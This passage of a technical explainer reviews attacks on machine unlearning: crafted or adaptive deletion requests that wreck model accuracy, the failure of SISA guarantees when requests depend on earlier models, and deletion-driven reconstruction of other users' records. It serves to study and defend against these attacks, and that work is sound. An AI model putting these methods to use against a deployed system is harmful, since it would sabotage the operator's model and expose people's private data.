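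This proof assumes that nobody else changes the data. On the image site, other users keep uploading and deleting photos, so even a requester who started with a complete copy of the training set could learn something by watching. The proof also assumes unlimited computing time. The number of ways to choose 9,000 photos from 25,000 has more than 7,000 digits, so a real attacker needs a faster method than checking each one.

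Cianfarani and Cohen try a shortcut based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. A training point's Shapley value is the average rise in accuracy from adding it when points are added one at a time in random order. The fixed Shapley requester calculates these values once and deletes the most valuable points first. The adaptive requester recalculates the values as the data shrinks.

A training set of three photos shows why recalculating helps. One photo belongs to group A, which makes up a third of uploads, and two belong to group B, which makes up the rest. Deleting the A photo adds 1/6 to the error, deleting both B photos adds 1/3, and deleting only one B photo adds nothing. Yet all three photos have a Shapley value of 1/6, which is a photo's average contribution over every order in which the photos could be added. The A photo always contributes 1/6, while each B photo contributes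 1/3 when it comes before the other B photo, as it does in half of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Cianfarani and Cohen use this dataset to prove that the fixed requester isn't optimal when it has one deletion.

With two deletions, the fixed requester in effect picks two photos at random, and the expected added error is 2/9, or about 22%. The adaptive requester also starts at random. If it deletes a B photo first, the other B photo's value rises to 1/3, so it deletes that one next. This raises the expected added error to 5/18, or about 28%. The most damaging choice, deleting both B photos, adds 33%.

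The adaptive requester did better without learning anything from the operator, since anyone who has the three photos can do the same calculation in advance. By Cianfarani and Cohen's definition, a requester who can work out the whole list from the starting data is nonadaptive. The advantage of "adaptive" Shapley over fixed Shapley therefore doesn't conflict with the proof, which compares the best possible requesters. Recalculating only improves a plan that was not the best to begin with.

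In Cianfarani and Cohen's experiments, the adaptive requester did far more damage than the fixed one. They trained a ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, reaching roughly 88% accuracy, then deleted 9,000 images in batches of 1,000, retraining each time. Averaged over four trials, accuracy fell to 83.2% with random deletions, 81.6% with the fixed Shapley requester, and 62.7% with the adaptive one. Exact Shapley values would have taken far too long to compute, so they estimated them with a simpler classifier that uses the network's internal features. They think this estimate explains why the fixed requester did only slightly more damage than random deletion.

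They also simulated users who act alone. Some asked for deletion when the model classified their image confidently, and others when a test could detect that their image had been in the training data. Both groups did roughly as much damage as random deletions, and letting them react to each new model made almost no difference. An individual version of the Shapley requester did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

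The experiment didn't compare the 62.7% with the result of a simpler attack, such as deleting whole classes. Each of the ten classes had about 2,500 images, so an attacker could delete three of them with about 7,500 requests. The retrained model couldn't recognise anything in those classes, so its accuracy would be at most 70%. If it did as well as before on the other seven, it would score about 62%. Recalculating Shapley values may therefore be no better than this simpler attack. Both attacks require control over the deletion of about a third of the training set, which would take something closer to an organised boycott than a few accounts.

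SCRUB, an approximate method, gave very different results. It trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on the undeleted data and to differ from it on the deleted points. Accuracy rose after the first batch, probably because the method gives the model extra training, and afterwards fell only slightly or not at all. The fixed Shapley requester did no visible damage in 9,000 deletions. The adaptive requester did more damage than the fixed one after about 3,000 deletions, but the gap was much smaller than under retraining. When the operator fine-tuned the model with random labels on the deleted images, the pattern was similar to that under retraining.

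Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist these requests better than others. But SCRUB's result stays far above the 62.7% that retraining gives, which probably means the model is still using what it learned from the deleted images.

### Deleting points that were never there

If an operator retrains from scratch, a request to delete a photo that isn't in the training set has no effect. Many approximate unlearning methods are less safe because they calculate the change to the model from whatever the user submits.

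A false deletion request can break the linear filter from the earlier examples. The filter's parameters are θ = Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the operator can unlearn a genuine photo exactly by subtracting its term. The four clean photos give θ = (4, 0). Suppose a user asks the operator to unlearn an "unsafe" photo at (5, 0) that was never in the training set. If the operator subtracts its term without checking, θ becomes (−1, 0) and the filter misclassifies all four clean photos.

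On the image site, a user would normally select a stored photo and press "delete", so they couldn't submit an altered version. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, describe a service where they could. One company trains a model and gives it to a cloud provider, which runs it and handles deletion requests. The provider doesn't have the training data, so users must upload whatever they want it to forget. A malicious user can upload altered versions of images that were in the training set.

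Hu and colleagues call the result over-unlearning, meaning that the model loses more than it would have if the user had submitted the original images. Their attacker sees only the model's class probabilities and uses them to nudge each image towards the decision boundary, where the model gives two classes equal probability. People can't easily see the changes. Hu and colleagues reason that unlearning such an image moves the boundary further than unlearning a typical one.

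In a test on CIFAR-10, the unlearning method overwrote the submitted images with random noise. Before unlearning, the model recognised 87.8% of airplanes. Unlearning 400 genuine airplane images reduced this to 81.7%, and unlearning 400 altered ones reduced it to about 29.5%. With 2,000 altered images, it fell to around 2%. The loss was mostly confined to that class, since accuracy over all ten classes was 66.4% after the 2,000 altered images, compared with 78.7% after the genuine ones.

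The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. When Hu and colleagues pushed the 2,000 images towards the "cat" region, the model labeled 378 test airplanes as cats, compared with five after ordinary unlearning.

The effect varied a lot between datasets. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, overall accuracy fell by up to 17.4 percentage points more than under ordinary unlearning, but on CIFAR-100 the extra drop was at most 0.6 points. A simpler attack, which blends each airplane with a picture of a cat, lowered accuracy on the "cat" class by at most 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 and had no effect on the other two datasets.

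Attackers who know more can do far more damage with far fewer images. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, attacked gradient ascent, which unlearns by raising the model's loss on the submitted images. Write X for those images and R for the undeleted data. A single unlearning step of size η changes the loss on R by approximately

η ∇L(R) · ∇L(X).

The attacker wants the loss on R after unlearning to be as large as possible, so that the step meant to erase X also erases what the model learned from other data. Huang, Liu and colleagues calculate how each pixel in X affects that loss, then change the pixels to increase it.

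An attacker with full access to the model who submitted ten altered images for deletion reduced accuracy on the undeleted CIFAR-10 data by an average of 90.7 percentage points. On ImageNet, the average drop was 32 points with ten images, with wide variation, and 96.7 points with 100 images. In the worst cases, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Adding terms to the unlearning method meant to protect the undeleted data barely helped, even when the attacker had prepared the images for a different variant of the method.

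Huang, Liu and colleagues also describe a version for an attacker who can't see inside the model but can repeatedly ask what the loss would be after unlearning some candidate images. An ordinary user could find this out only by sending the request and having the operator carry it out. The reported damage is also uncertain. In their abstract, Huang, Liu and colleagues give a test accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results show drops of at most 42 points when the attacker starts from training images and 67 points when starting from random pixels. Either drop would leave accuracy well above 8.5%.

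More practically, an attacker can prepare the images on their own model. A deletion request for ten such images reduced the target model's accuracy by 48.4 points on average, while a request for a hundred reduced it by only 3.6 points.

### Checking that the point was really there

An operator can stop all of these attacks by checking that each submitted image matches one in the training set, but the match has to be exact. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* that a service without the training data can still keep a table of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each training image. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the operator rejects the request.

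A strict check would turn away honest users who may no longer have the exact file, since saving a photo again as a JPEG changes many pixels slightly. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested tolerant checks, which accept an image if it is close enough to a stored fingerprint, a stored summary of its features, or the original pixels. Most of these worked fairly well against unrestricted alterations. When the attacker kept the alterations small, which weakened the attack only a little, most checks did worse than guessing because the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were.

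If the operator has kept the training data, a cleaner solution is to use the submitted image only to find the closest stored image, and then unlearn the stored one, so that altered pixels never reach the unlearning method. An attacker can still choose which genuine images to submit, and that choice matters under gradient ascent. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set separately. The error on the undeleted data was 3.8% for a normal set and 30.9% for the worst one.

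### Valid requests that break approximate unlearning

Losing ten images out of 50,000 can't explain an error of 30.9%. A model retrained without them would be almost unchanged, so the damage must come from the unlearning method.

Jasiorski and colleagues compared unlearning methods on the same 25 deletions from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Fisher unlearning adds random noise to the parameters, scaled by how much the model's predictions depend on each one. Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted points and shifts them in one step. In one version of the test, the 25 images came from a single class. In the other, they selected the images with the "worst logits" (logits are the model's raw output scores). The figures for the two approximate methods, Fisher and influence unlearning, come from representative runs.

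| 25 deleted images | Accuracy after full retraining | After Fisher unlearning | After influence unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one class | 98.87% | 84.36% | 90.16% |
| Worst logits | 98.72% | 78.19% | 11.71% |

Accuracy before the deletions was 99.02%. Choosing which images to delete by their scores had almost no effect on the retrained model's accuracy but severely reduced the accuracy of the model that used influence unlearning. To choose images this way, an attacker has to see the model's outputs on the training images. The attacker also has to get the chosen images deleted, which on the image site could mean persuading up to 25 strangers.

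Unlearning methods can fail even without an attacker. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the data with Fisher unlearning, accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the same as a model that always predicts one class. After influence unlearning of 5% of CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 16% to 88%, depending on the settings. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage in an attack comes from the attacker's skill and how much from a badly tuned method.

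Ma and colleagues handle this better, by tuning each method until it removes ordinary images with little loss of accuracy, and only then attacking it. Their attacker doesn't rely on deletions alone, but first contributes data that helps the model. The attacker creates a few synthetic images that summarise the whole training set, by minimising

‖average of φ(x) over real images − average of φ(m) over synthetic images‖²,

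where φ extracts features from an image with a neural network, and the calculation averages over many such networks. The operator trains on the synthetic images, and the attacker then asks for exactly those images to be deleted. Every request is valid and would pass a hash check.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker contributed 100 such images, or 0.2% of the training set, and the model's accuracy before unlearning was 89.52%.

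| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning ordinary images | After unlearning the attacker's images |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 86.01% | 10.25% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.39% | 69.79% |
| First-order | 89.30% | 67.36% |
| Second-order | 89.58% | 57.51% |

For these results, the attacker knew the entire training set. Attackers who knew between 1% and 10% of it still reduced accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the attack works against exact unlearning, and it shouldn't, because retraining without the 100 images gives the model that the operator would have had if the attacker had never contributed. They also assume that the operator can't fine-tune the model on other users' data afterwards. In Jasiorski and colleagues' tests, such fine-tuning repaired most of the damage from approximate unlearning, though influence unlearning of the worst-logit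 images made the model harder to repair.

### Long sequences of requests

All the approximate methods in these attacks start from the current model, so small errors can build up over repeated requests. If a model lost 1% of its remaining accuracy with each update, it would have 78% of its original accuracy after 25 updates and 5% after 300.

Deletion requests alone can damage language models, which are too expensive to retrain for every request. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to delete data from Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Deleting everything at once had little effect on the model's knowledge of the remaining data, but when the requests were handled one after another, accuracy on that data had dropped sharply by the 25th.

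Xu and colleagues give three reasons why a series of deletion requests can damage a model. Requests often overlap, so successive updates suppress the same common words until the model can hardly use them. Individual updates can be unstable, and the parameters gradually drift away from values that worked. Their method, FIT, addresses these problems in turn. It skips passages that largely repeat earlier requests, unless omitting a passage noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. It uses a gentler unlearning method on text that strongly affects the model, and it changes only the layers most relevant to each request. They tested FIT on sequences of up to 300 requests and on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and report that the models kept most of their general ability.

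Simpler methods can also avoid collapse. Cianfarani and Cohen's models went through nine rounds of SCRUB, with 1,000 deletions in each, and lost little or no accuracy. Unlike plain gradient ascent, SCRUB also trains on the remaining data, which probably keeps errors from building up. The operator can also limit the number of updates. The image site processes its requests every Friday, so an attacker who sends thousands in a week enlarges one batch without causing extra updates. At that rate, reaching 300 updates would take almost six years.

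Xu and colleagues' threat model includes a malicious user who sends a large number of deletion requests to make the model collapse. But the attacks they say FIT resists are attempts to recover deleted knowledge by fine-tuning the model or storing its parameters at lower precision. The evidence that a deliberate flood would work is therefore indirect. Ordinary requests ruined a model that used gradient ascent, and an attacker who chose heavily overlapping texts should need fewer requests.

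A real attacker's deletion requests would also be mixed with honest requests from other users. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest that the honest requests could add to the damage or reduce it by steadying the model, and they leave the question to future work.

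## Why do unlearning guarantees fail when requests depend on earlier models?

SISA avoids the errors that build up in approximate methods because it retrains every affected shard without the deleted photos. But the proof that its result matches full retraining implicitly assumes that which photos are deleted is independent of the random choices the operator made in training, such as which photo went into which shard.

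Suppose the operator randomly assigns photos to ten shards. If users choose their deletions in advance, the remaining photos are still randomly assigned. But if users delete only photos from shard 7, that shard shrinks while the other nine stay full, which a new random assignment would almost never produce. Users can't see the shards, but they can see the filter's outputs, which depend on how the photos were assigned.

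### Reading the shards from the votes

Gupta and colleagues show how badly the guarantee can fail, using a training set with exactly two copies of every photo. The operator splits the copies at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for any photo in its shard and "don't know" for any other. The ensemble returns the most common answer.

| Where the two copies land | Probability | The three models' answers | Ensemble |
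|---|---|---|---|
| Different shards | 2/3 | label, label, don't know | correct |
| Same shard | 1/3 | label, don't know, don't know | wrong |

The ensemble's prediction for a photo therefore reveals whether its two copies share a shard. With 90 different photos, each stored twice, the ensemble gets about 60 right, and the requester deletes both copies of each of those. SISA correctly removes them from the models that held them. The other 30 photos each have both copies in one shard, so the ensemble now gets all of them wrong. If the operator had retrained from scratch, it would have divided the remaining copies into new shards, and the new ensemble would have got about 20 of the 30 right.

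Under full retraining, a requester who knows the whole training set learns nothing more from observing the models. Under SISA, even that requester can learn something, because the models depend on the shard assignment, which isn't in the data. Requests can also depend on earlier models without any bad intent. For example, someone may well ask for a photo's deletion because the filter has clearly memorized it.

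The requester in this attack needs to see only the first model, and only once, so the guarantee can fail in the two-round setting. Gupta and colleagues count such a requester as adaptive, but the requester is nonadaptive under Cianfarani and Cohen's looser definition because it sees only the first model. A guarantee for "nonadaptive" requests therefore may or may not cover this attack, depending on which definition it uses.

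### A definition that takes the requests into account

Gupta and colleagues' (α, β, γ) guarantee handles the problem by judging the updated model in light of the requests that led to it. Written out in full, the inequality introduced earlier is

Pr[updated model ∈ E | u¹, …, uᵗ] ≤ exp(α) · Pr[model retrained on Dᵗ ∈ E] + β.

The vertical bar means "given", and the inequality may fail with probability at most γ.

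After the deletions in the example, SISA produces an ensemble that misclassifies every remaining photo with probability 1. Retraining produces such an ensemble only if each of the 30 pairs happens to land together, which has probability (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 in a million billion. With β = 0, α would therefore have to be at least 33. More photos push the required α higher, and Gupta and colleagues prove that no fixed α works when β and γ are below 1/4.

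The definition's one-sided inequality rules out results that would make an observer almost certain that the operator didn't retrain, such as the ensemble failing on every remaining photo, but it allows results that make an observer more confident that the operator did retrain.

### Hiding the random choices

An operator can repair the guarantee by hiding its random choices. Gupta and colleagues prove that a nonadaptive guarantee becomes an adaptive one if the published outputs are differentially private with respect to those choices. The argument has five steps:

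1. Imagine that the operator makes all its random choices at the start and keeps them in a secret list r = (r₁, …, rₘ), drawing each entry independently. Once r and the requests are fixed, so are all the models.
2. The operator adds noise to what it publishes. Changing one entry of r can then raise the probability of any published history by at most a factor of exp(ε), plus a small δ.
3. The requester works out the requests from the published history. Processing an output can't reveal more than the output itself does, so the requests are differentially private in r too.
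4. Differential privacy limits how much the whole list of requests can reveal about r. Except with probability √δ′ over the requests, every set F of possible lists satisfies Pr[r ∈ F | requests] ≤ exp(ε′) · Pr[r ∈ F] + √δ′.
5. The right-hand side describes random choices that have nothing to do with the requests. This is the nonadaptive case, where the original guarantee already holds.

Putting the two inequalities together turns an (α, β, γ) guarantee for nonadaptive requests into one for adaptive requests, with parameters

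α + ε′, exp(ε′)β + √δ′ and γ + √δ′.

Ordinary SISA doesn't fit step 1 because its shards aren't independent. A photo in shard 1 can't also be in shard 2. Gupta and colleagues instead include each photo in each of k shards with probability 1/k, regardless of the other shards. A photo may then land in several shards or in none. With ten shards, about 35% of photos (0.9¹⁰) would land in none.

The operator can publish a noisy result of the models' vote. One standard method picks each label with probability proportional to exp(ε₀ × votes / 2), where ε₀ is the privacy loss from one answer. If seven of ten models vote "unsafe", three vote "safe", and ε₀ = 1, the method picks "unsafe" 88% of the time. If one model changed its vote to "safe", that would fall to 73%, so a single answer reveals little about any one shard. Many answers together reveal more, and the operator has to retrain from scratch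 when they use up its privacy budget.

This use of differential privacy protects the random seeds, not the training records. The guarantee would hold even if the operator published every training photo, as long as the shard assignment stayed secret. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that anyone's photos stay private.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants make its guarantee too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. When δ is negligible, ε′ grows like ε²m and δ′ shrinks like exp(−ε²m). As a rough calculation, ignoring unspecified constants, bringing √δ′ down to 1% requires ε²m to be about 9.2. This also adds 9.2 to α, which would allow some set of models to be 10,000 times more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The theorem also requires ε to be at most 1/2, so the operator would need at least 37 shards to get even this guarantee.

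### Testing SISA with real images

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether SISA fails with neural networks and images that have no exact copies. They trained ensembles with two and six shards on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and let the requester see every shard's model.

A network tends to be more confident about images it was trained on. The requester therefore guesses that each image belongs to the shard whose model is most confident in the correct label. The requester then deletes every image that seems to be in the first half of the shards, which removes about half of the training set.

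Each run scores 1 if the models from the targeted shards end up less accurate on average than the others, and 0 otherwise. Full retraining splits the data into new shards, so the first half of the models should not tend to be less accurate, and the average score should be 0.5. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over 300 runs. It also shows the results with the most noise that Gupta and colleagues added to the training gradients, and the ensemble's accuracy before any deletion.

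| Dataset, shards | Shards guessed correctly (by chance) | Score, no noise | Score, most noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 30.3% (16.7%) | 0.890–0.952 | 0.490–0.603 | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 65.5% (50%) | 0.947–0.987 | 0.493–0.607 | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 | 24.8% (16.7%) | 0.819–0.899 | 0.477–0.590 | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 59.7% (50%) | 0.976–0.999 | 0.497–0.610 | 86.3% | 78.1% |
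| MNIST, 6 | 20.1% (16.7%) | 0.849–0.922 | 0.493–0.607 | 97.8% | 92.3% |
| MNIST, 2 | 54.0% (50%) | 0.927–0.976 | 0.497–0.610 | 97.1% | 95.7% |

Without noise, SISA clearly fails to match retraining in all six settings, even where the requester's guesses are barely better than chance. On MNIST with two shards, the requester guessed the correct shard for only 54% of images, yet the targeted shard performed worse in about 95% of runs. Small errors in individual guesses average out over thousands of deletions.

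The noise limits how much each model reveals about any one training image, and so about which shard holds it. Gupta and colleagues used far less noise than their theorem requires, and conclude that modest amounts are enough to break the attack because every interval then includes 0.5. That conclusion is a little too strong, because all six intervals are centred above 0.5. Their centres average about 0.55 over 1,800 runs, roughly four standard errors above 0.5, so a small part of the effect probably survived. The noise also lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 9.4 percentage points.

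In another test, the requester saw only the ensemble's predictions. The training set was 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, split into three shards. Each model gave a new image the label of its nearest training image, or no answer if none was close enough. Deleting 200 or more correctly classified images produced a detectable difference from retraining. Gupta and colleagues chose the accuracy cutoff that made the difference look largest, which may exaggerate its statistical significance.

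These tests disprove the guarantee, but they don't show that a few deletions can do noticeable harm. The requesters deleted between a fifth and a half of the data, and much of the resulting loss of accuracy would have happened under full retraining too.

### Methods with nothing to reveal

A requester can exploit a method's random choices only if those choices were made before the requests and still affect the model afterwards. A deterministic method makes no random choices. For example, the linear filter from earlier sections matches retraining after any list of genuine deletions, however the requester chose them.

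Other methods are safe because their guarantee depends on randomness drawn after the request arrives. They work for strongly convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Suppose each training step halves the distance to that point. After 20 steps, about a millionth of the original distance remains, wherever the parameters started. The operator then adds fresh noise large enough to hide what remains. The requester can't have based a request on noise that didn't exist yet. Some versions of Descent-to-Delete, which Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi published in 2021, work this way. Retraining from scratch is safe for the same reason if the operator draws new seeds each time.

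A neural network's training loss doesn't have a single lowest point, so two training runs can end with very different weights, and a little noise won't hide which run produced the model. Gupta and colleagues mention a compromise in which the operator trains a network on data that nobody will delete and uses users' data only for a convex final stage.

### When the requests carry the deleted record

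All these repairs are meant to make the updated model look like a retrained one. Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that this is not enough, because later requests can preserve information about a record after its deletion.

In one example, the operator publishes the sum of the records. If the sum is negative, everyone whose record is negative asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone whose record is positive does.

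| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records deleted | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Second published sum | 2 | −2 |

An outsider who knows this rule and sees only the second sum can tell whether the middle record was −1 or 1. The operator has deleted that record and retrained perfectly, but which other records were deleted still depends on its value.

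Something similar could happen on the image site. Suppose the filter reveals that a person's photos were in the training data, and many members of that person's community then withdraw theirs. The next filter may do badly on photos of that community, which would reveal the person's affiliation even though the person's own photos have been deleted.

Added records can also preserve a deleted one. Chourasia and Shah consider an operator that publishes the median of its records. If the records are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the median is 30. A requester who sees this replaces the 10 and the 50 with copies of 30. The owner of the original 30 then replaces it with 99, which leaves 20, 30, 30, 40 and 99. The median is still 30, so it reveals the deleted value. A requester who replaces records at random before the owner deletes the original in round 10 succeeds at least 99% of the time.

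How serious these examples are for the operator depends on who makes the requests. Chourasia and Shah let the attacker design the rule the requester follows, but don't let the attacker see what the requester saw. If the two are working together, the requester could tell the attacker the first median, and no unlearning method can prevent that. The examples are more serious when the trace comes from honest people's reactions to earlier models, because then the information leaks without anyone deliberately passing it on.

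The other objection holds even when requests are fixed in advance. Operators may keep hidden information about past data to speed up later updates, and a guarantee that applies to each release separately allows a little of it to leak every time. Suppose an operator publishes the number of unsafe photos each week, secretly adds 1 if a certain deleted photo was unsafe, and then adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 1. Each release satisfies the guarantee with α = 1. But if the attacker knows the true count and it doesn't change, averaging 100 releases reduces the typical error to about 0.14, which is small enough to detect the extra 1.

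The example in Chourasia and Shah's proof doesn't establish this. One deleted photo shifts the release in round i by only 1/i, and these shifts shrink too quickly to reveal much. With noise of scale 1, even an attacker who saw every release from round 10 onwards would guess correctly at most about 58% of the time. Chourasia and Shah conclude otherwise because they add up the worst possible leak from each round, but those worst cases almost never occur together.

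### Comparing with a world that never saw the record

Chourasia and Shah therefore propose a different standard. The operator must keep no hidden state that depends on past data, and the updated model must be close to the output of some procedure π that never sees the deleted record or any request influenced by it:

R(updated model ‖ π(original data with the record replaced)) ≤ ε.

R is the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The procedure π can even ignore the data altogether, but retraining on the current data doesn't qualify when requests are adaptive, because the deleted record may have influenced which data are left.

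They also have a way of turning a nonadaptive guarantee into an adaptive one, but theirs requires privacy for the records that remain, not for the random seeds. If a method satisfies the standard with ε₁ for nonadaptive requests, and each model is differentially private with ε₂ for the remaining records, then the method satisfies it with

ε₁ + pε₂

for a requester who sees p earlier models. The simpler of their two limits on an attacker's advantage (the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates) is √(2ε). With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, that limit is 0.2 after one observed model. After 49, it reaches 1 and rules nothing out.

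This standard requires some privacy for the remaining records. Suppose one test on the first model detects a record with an advantage of 0.5, and another test on the final model distinguishes two chosen datasets with the same advantage. The requester runs the first test and converts the database into one of those two datasets, depending on the result. Even after the record is deleted, an attacker who sees only the final model can detect whether the record was in the original data with an advantage of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

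Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, object that the standard forbids services people reasonably want, such as a public bulletin board where users can post messages and later remove them. Suppose a requester deletes Alice's message, then deletes Bob's if hers mentioned him and Charlie's if it didn't. Anyone who looks at the board afterwards can infer whether she mentioned Bob from whose message is missing. A procedure that never saw Alice's message could not reproduce this, so the board fails the standard even though it removed everything it was asked to remove. Exact sums fail for similar reasons.

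An earlier definition, deletion-as-control, takes the opposite view. It compares the operator's internal state with what that state would have been if Alice had never contributed but everyone else had acted as if she had. Under this definition, the operator isn't responsible for other people's reactions, and perfect retraining meets the standard. This seems the more workable standard for the image site, since the operator can't undo what users have already learned. But it doesn't protect Alice from the inference about her message, and an operator shouldn't tell her that it does.

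### What recent certificates assume

According to Cianfarani and Cohen, later work has refined Gupta and colleagues' results for adaptive requests, but nonadaptive definitions remain popular. For example, the certificate in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, October 2026) requires that requests not depend on any released model.

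Suppose 100 users leave one after another. Most certificates for sequences of deletions compare the latest model with one retrained without any of them, which becomes harder to match as deletions accumulate. Benarroch and colleagues instead compare it with the model that the same sequence of training and unlearning would have produced if only the hundredth user had never taken part. In that comparison, the operator still trains on the other 99 and unlearns them. The noise needed for each request then stays within a fixed limit, however many requests came earlier. However, the operator ends up with 100 separate certificates, which don't combine into a guarantee that the final model resembles one retrained without any of the 100 users.

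| | SISA | Gupta and colleagues | Chourasia and Shah | Benarroch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Retraining | Retraining | Any procedure that never sees the deleted record | The same history without the deleted group |
| Can requests depend on earlier models? | No | Yes, if outputs hide the seeds | Yes, if models protect the remaining records | No |
| Can the operator keep hidden state? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
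| Does the proof cover neural networks? | Yes | Yes | Only under conditions on the loss | No, only smooth, strongly convex problems |

Benarroch and colleagues make two further assumptions that would be hard to meet on the image site. They assume that the operator withdraws each old model when it publishes a new one, so that nobody can compare the two. But an attacker who has saved the old filter's answers can still compare them with the new filter's. They also assume that each request is independent of the others, which is false when one user's departure prompts another's.

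Benarroch and colleagues tested linked requests on a classifier of handwritten digits, using data from 200 writers. An attacker tried to tell whether a particular user's records had been deleted from the training set or had never been in it. The worst-case user contributed 16 identical copies of one mislabeled image, as a poisoner might. They measured the leak on a scale where 0 means the two cases are indistinguishable, and the certified upper limit was 0.30.

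| How the operator deleted the 16 records | Measured leak |
|---|---|
| One request | 0.15 |
| Two requests, certified separately | 0.36 |
| Four requests, certified separately | 0.56 |
| Eight requests, certified separately | 0.91 |

With eight requests, the leak was about three times the certified limit, even though each request had its own valid certificate. The leak stayed at 0.14 or below for an ordinary writer's records, no matter how the operator split the deletion.

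The operator can certify linked requests jointly, but this requires more noise. In Benarroch and colleagues' main setup, the formulas imply that if all requests are linked, the long-run noise is about 11 times as large with 5 corrective training steps per request and about 1.6 times as large with 51. The operator must also know which requests are linked. An attacker who spreads 16 photos over eight accounts would look like eight unrelated users, so the operator would certify the deletions separately.

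## What do repeated updates reveal about the people still in the data?

An operator who retrains from scratch every Friday still publishes a series of models, and anyone who saves them can compare each one with the next. Suppose the image site publishes only the sum of its users' ages. The three users are 25, 31 and 40, so the sum is 96. When the 31-year-old leaves, the sum falls to 65, and anyone who saw both sums can subtract them to get the deleted age, which is called a differencing attack. The first sum alone didn't reveal anyone's age, so the deletion caused the exposure.

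Someone's deletion can also expose people who stay in the data. Unlike a user who understands the risk and leaves anyway, they have not chosen to take it. Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this exposure with the median, which they define as the middle record, or the lower of the two middle records when the number of records is even. If the ages are 25, 31, 40, 52 and 60, the site publishes 40. When the 60-year-old leaves, it publishes 31, the age of someone who stayed. In a larger dataset, an attacker who owns many records above the median can keep deleting them, and every second deletion exposes the next age down.

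One objection to this example is that an exact median is already somebody's record, so the mistake is publishing it at all. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this objection and look for a task whose first answer is safe to publish.

### A safe answer that deletions make unsafe

For a dataset of whole numbers from 1 to n, with repeats allowed, CountMod is how many of the values 1 to n have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the count of only one value, so it changes CountMod by at most 1. The operator can therefore publish CountMod once with differential privacy by adding noise of size about 1/ε.

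Let n = 4, and suppose that other people own two records, a 2 and a 3. The attacker knows only that these hidden records are two different numbers. The attacker also controls 12 copies of each number, or 48 records in all. This is what happens without noise, with remainders in brackets:

| Attacker's deletions | Count of 1 | Count of 2 | Count of 3 | Count of 4 | CountMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
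| None yet | 12 (0) | 13 (1) | 13 (1) | 12 (0) | 0 |
| Two 1s and two 2s | 10 (1) | 11 (2) | 13 (1) | 12 (0) | 1 |
| One more 1 and one more 2 | 9 (0) | 10 (1) | 13 (1) | 12 (0) | 0 |
| Two 2s and two 3s | 9 (0) | 8 (2) | 11 (2) | 12 (0) | 2 |
| One more 2 and one more 3 | 9 (0) | 7 (1) | 10 (1) | 12 (0) | 0 |

At the start, CountMod is 0 whatever the hidden records are. Deleting two copies of a number raises its remainder by one, to 2 if the number has a hidden record and to 1 if it doesn't. So after the attacker deletes two copies each of 1 and 2, CountMod is the number of hidden records among them. Deleting a third copy of each restores the original remainders, and the attacker can ask another question. From the second answer, the attacker learns that 2 and 3 are both hidden records, so 1 and 4 are not.

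Modest noise would hide these answers when n = 4, but noise helps less as n grows. The attacker can ask n questions, and Dwork and Yekhanin showed in 2008 that n well-chosen counts are enough to reconstruct almost all the hidden records unless the errors are about as large as √n. For a million possible numbers, √n is 1,000, but a single private release with ε = 0.1 needs noise of only about 10.

This attacker has to control 3n² records to reconstruct n/2 others. Cohen and colleagues reduce that number by changing the task. They fix the n questions in advance, divide them into batches, and add blank records to the dataset. The operator must answer batch r when there are 3kr blanks. A private estimate of the number of blanks can identify the batch, because it only has to be accurate to within k. An attacker who owns the blanks deletes 3k at a time, so the operator answers one batch after another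 until the attacker has every count.

An operator can perform this task once with strong differential privacy. But if the operator repeats it accurately after every deletion, as perfect retraining does, an attacker who controls only ω(1) records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

The notation ω(1) means a number that grows without limit as the dataset grows, though perhaps extremely slowly. For example, the natural logarithm of the logarithm of n rises only from 2.6 to 3.0 as n goes from a million to a billion. But the notation ignores constants, so the number may not be small. Suppose a single release must satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 and may fail 5% of the time, and the attacker accepts errors on 1% of the possible numbers. Taken at face value, the proof's formulas give about 180,000 blanks for the attack, whether there are a billion possible numbers or a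 trillion.

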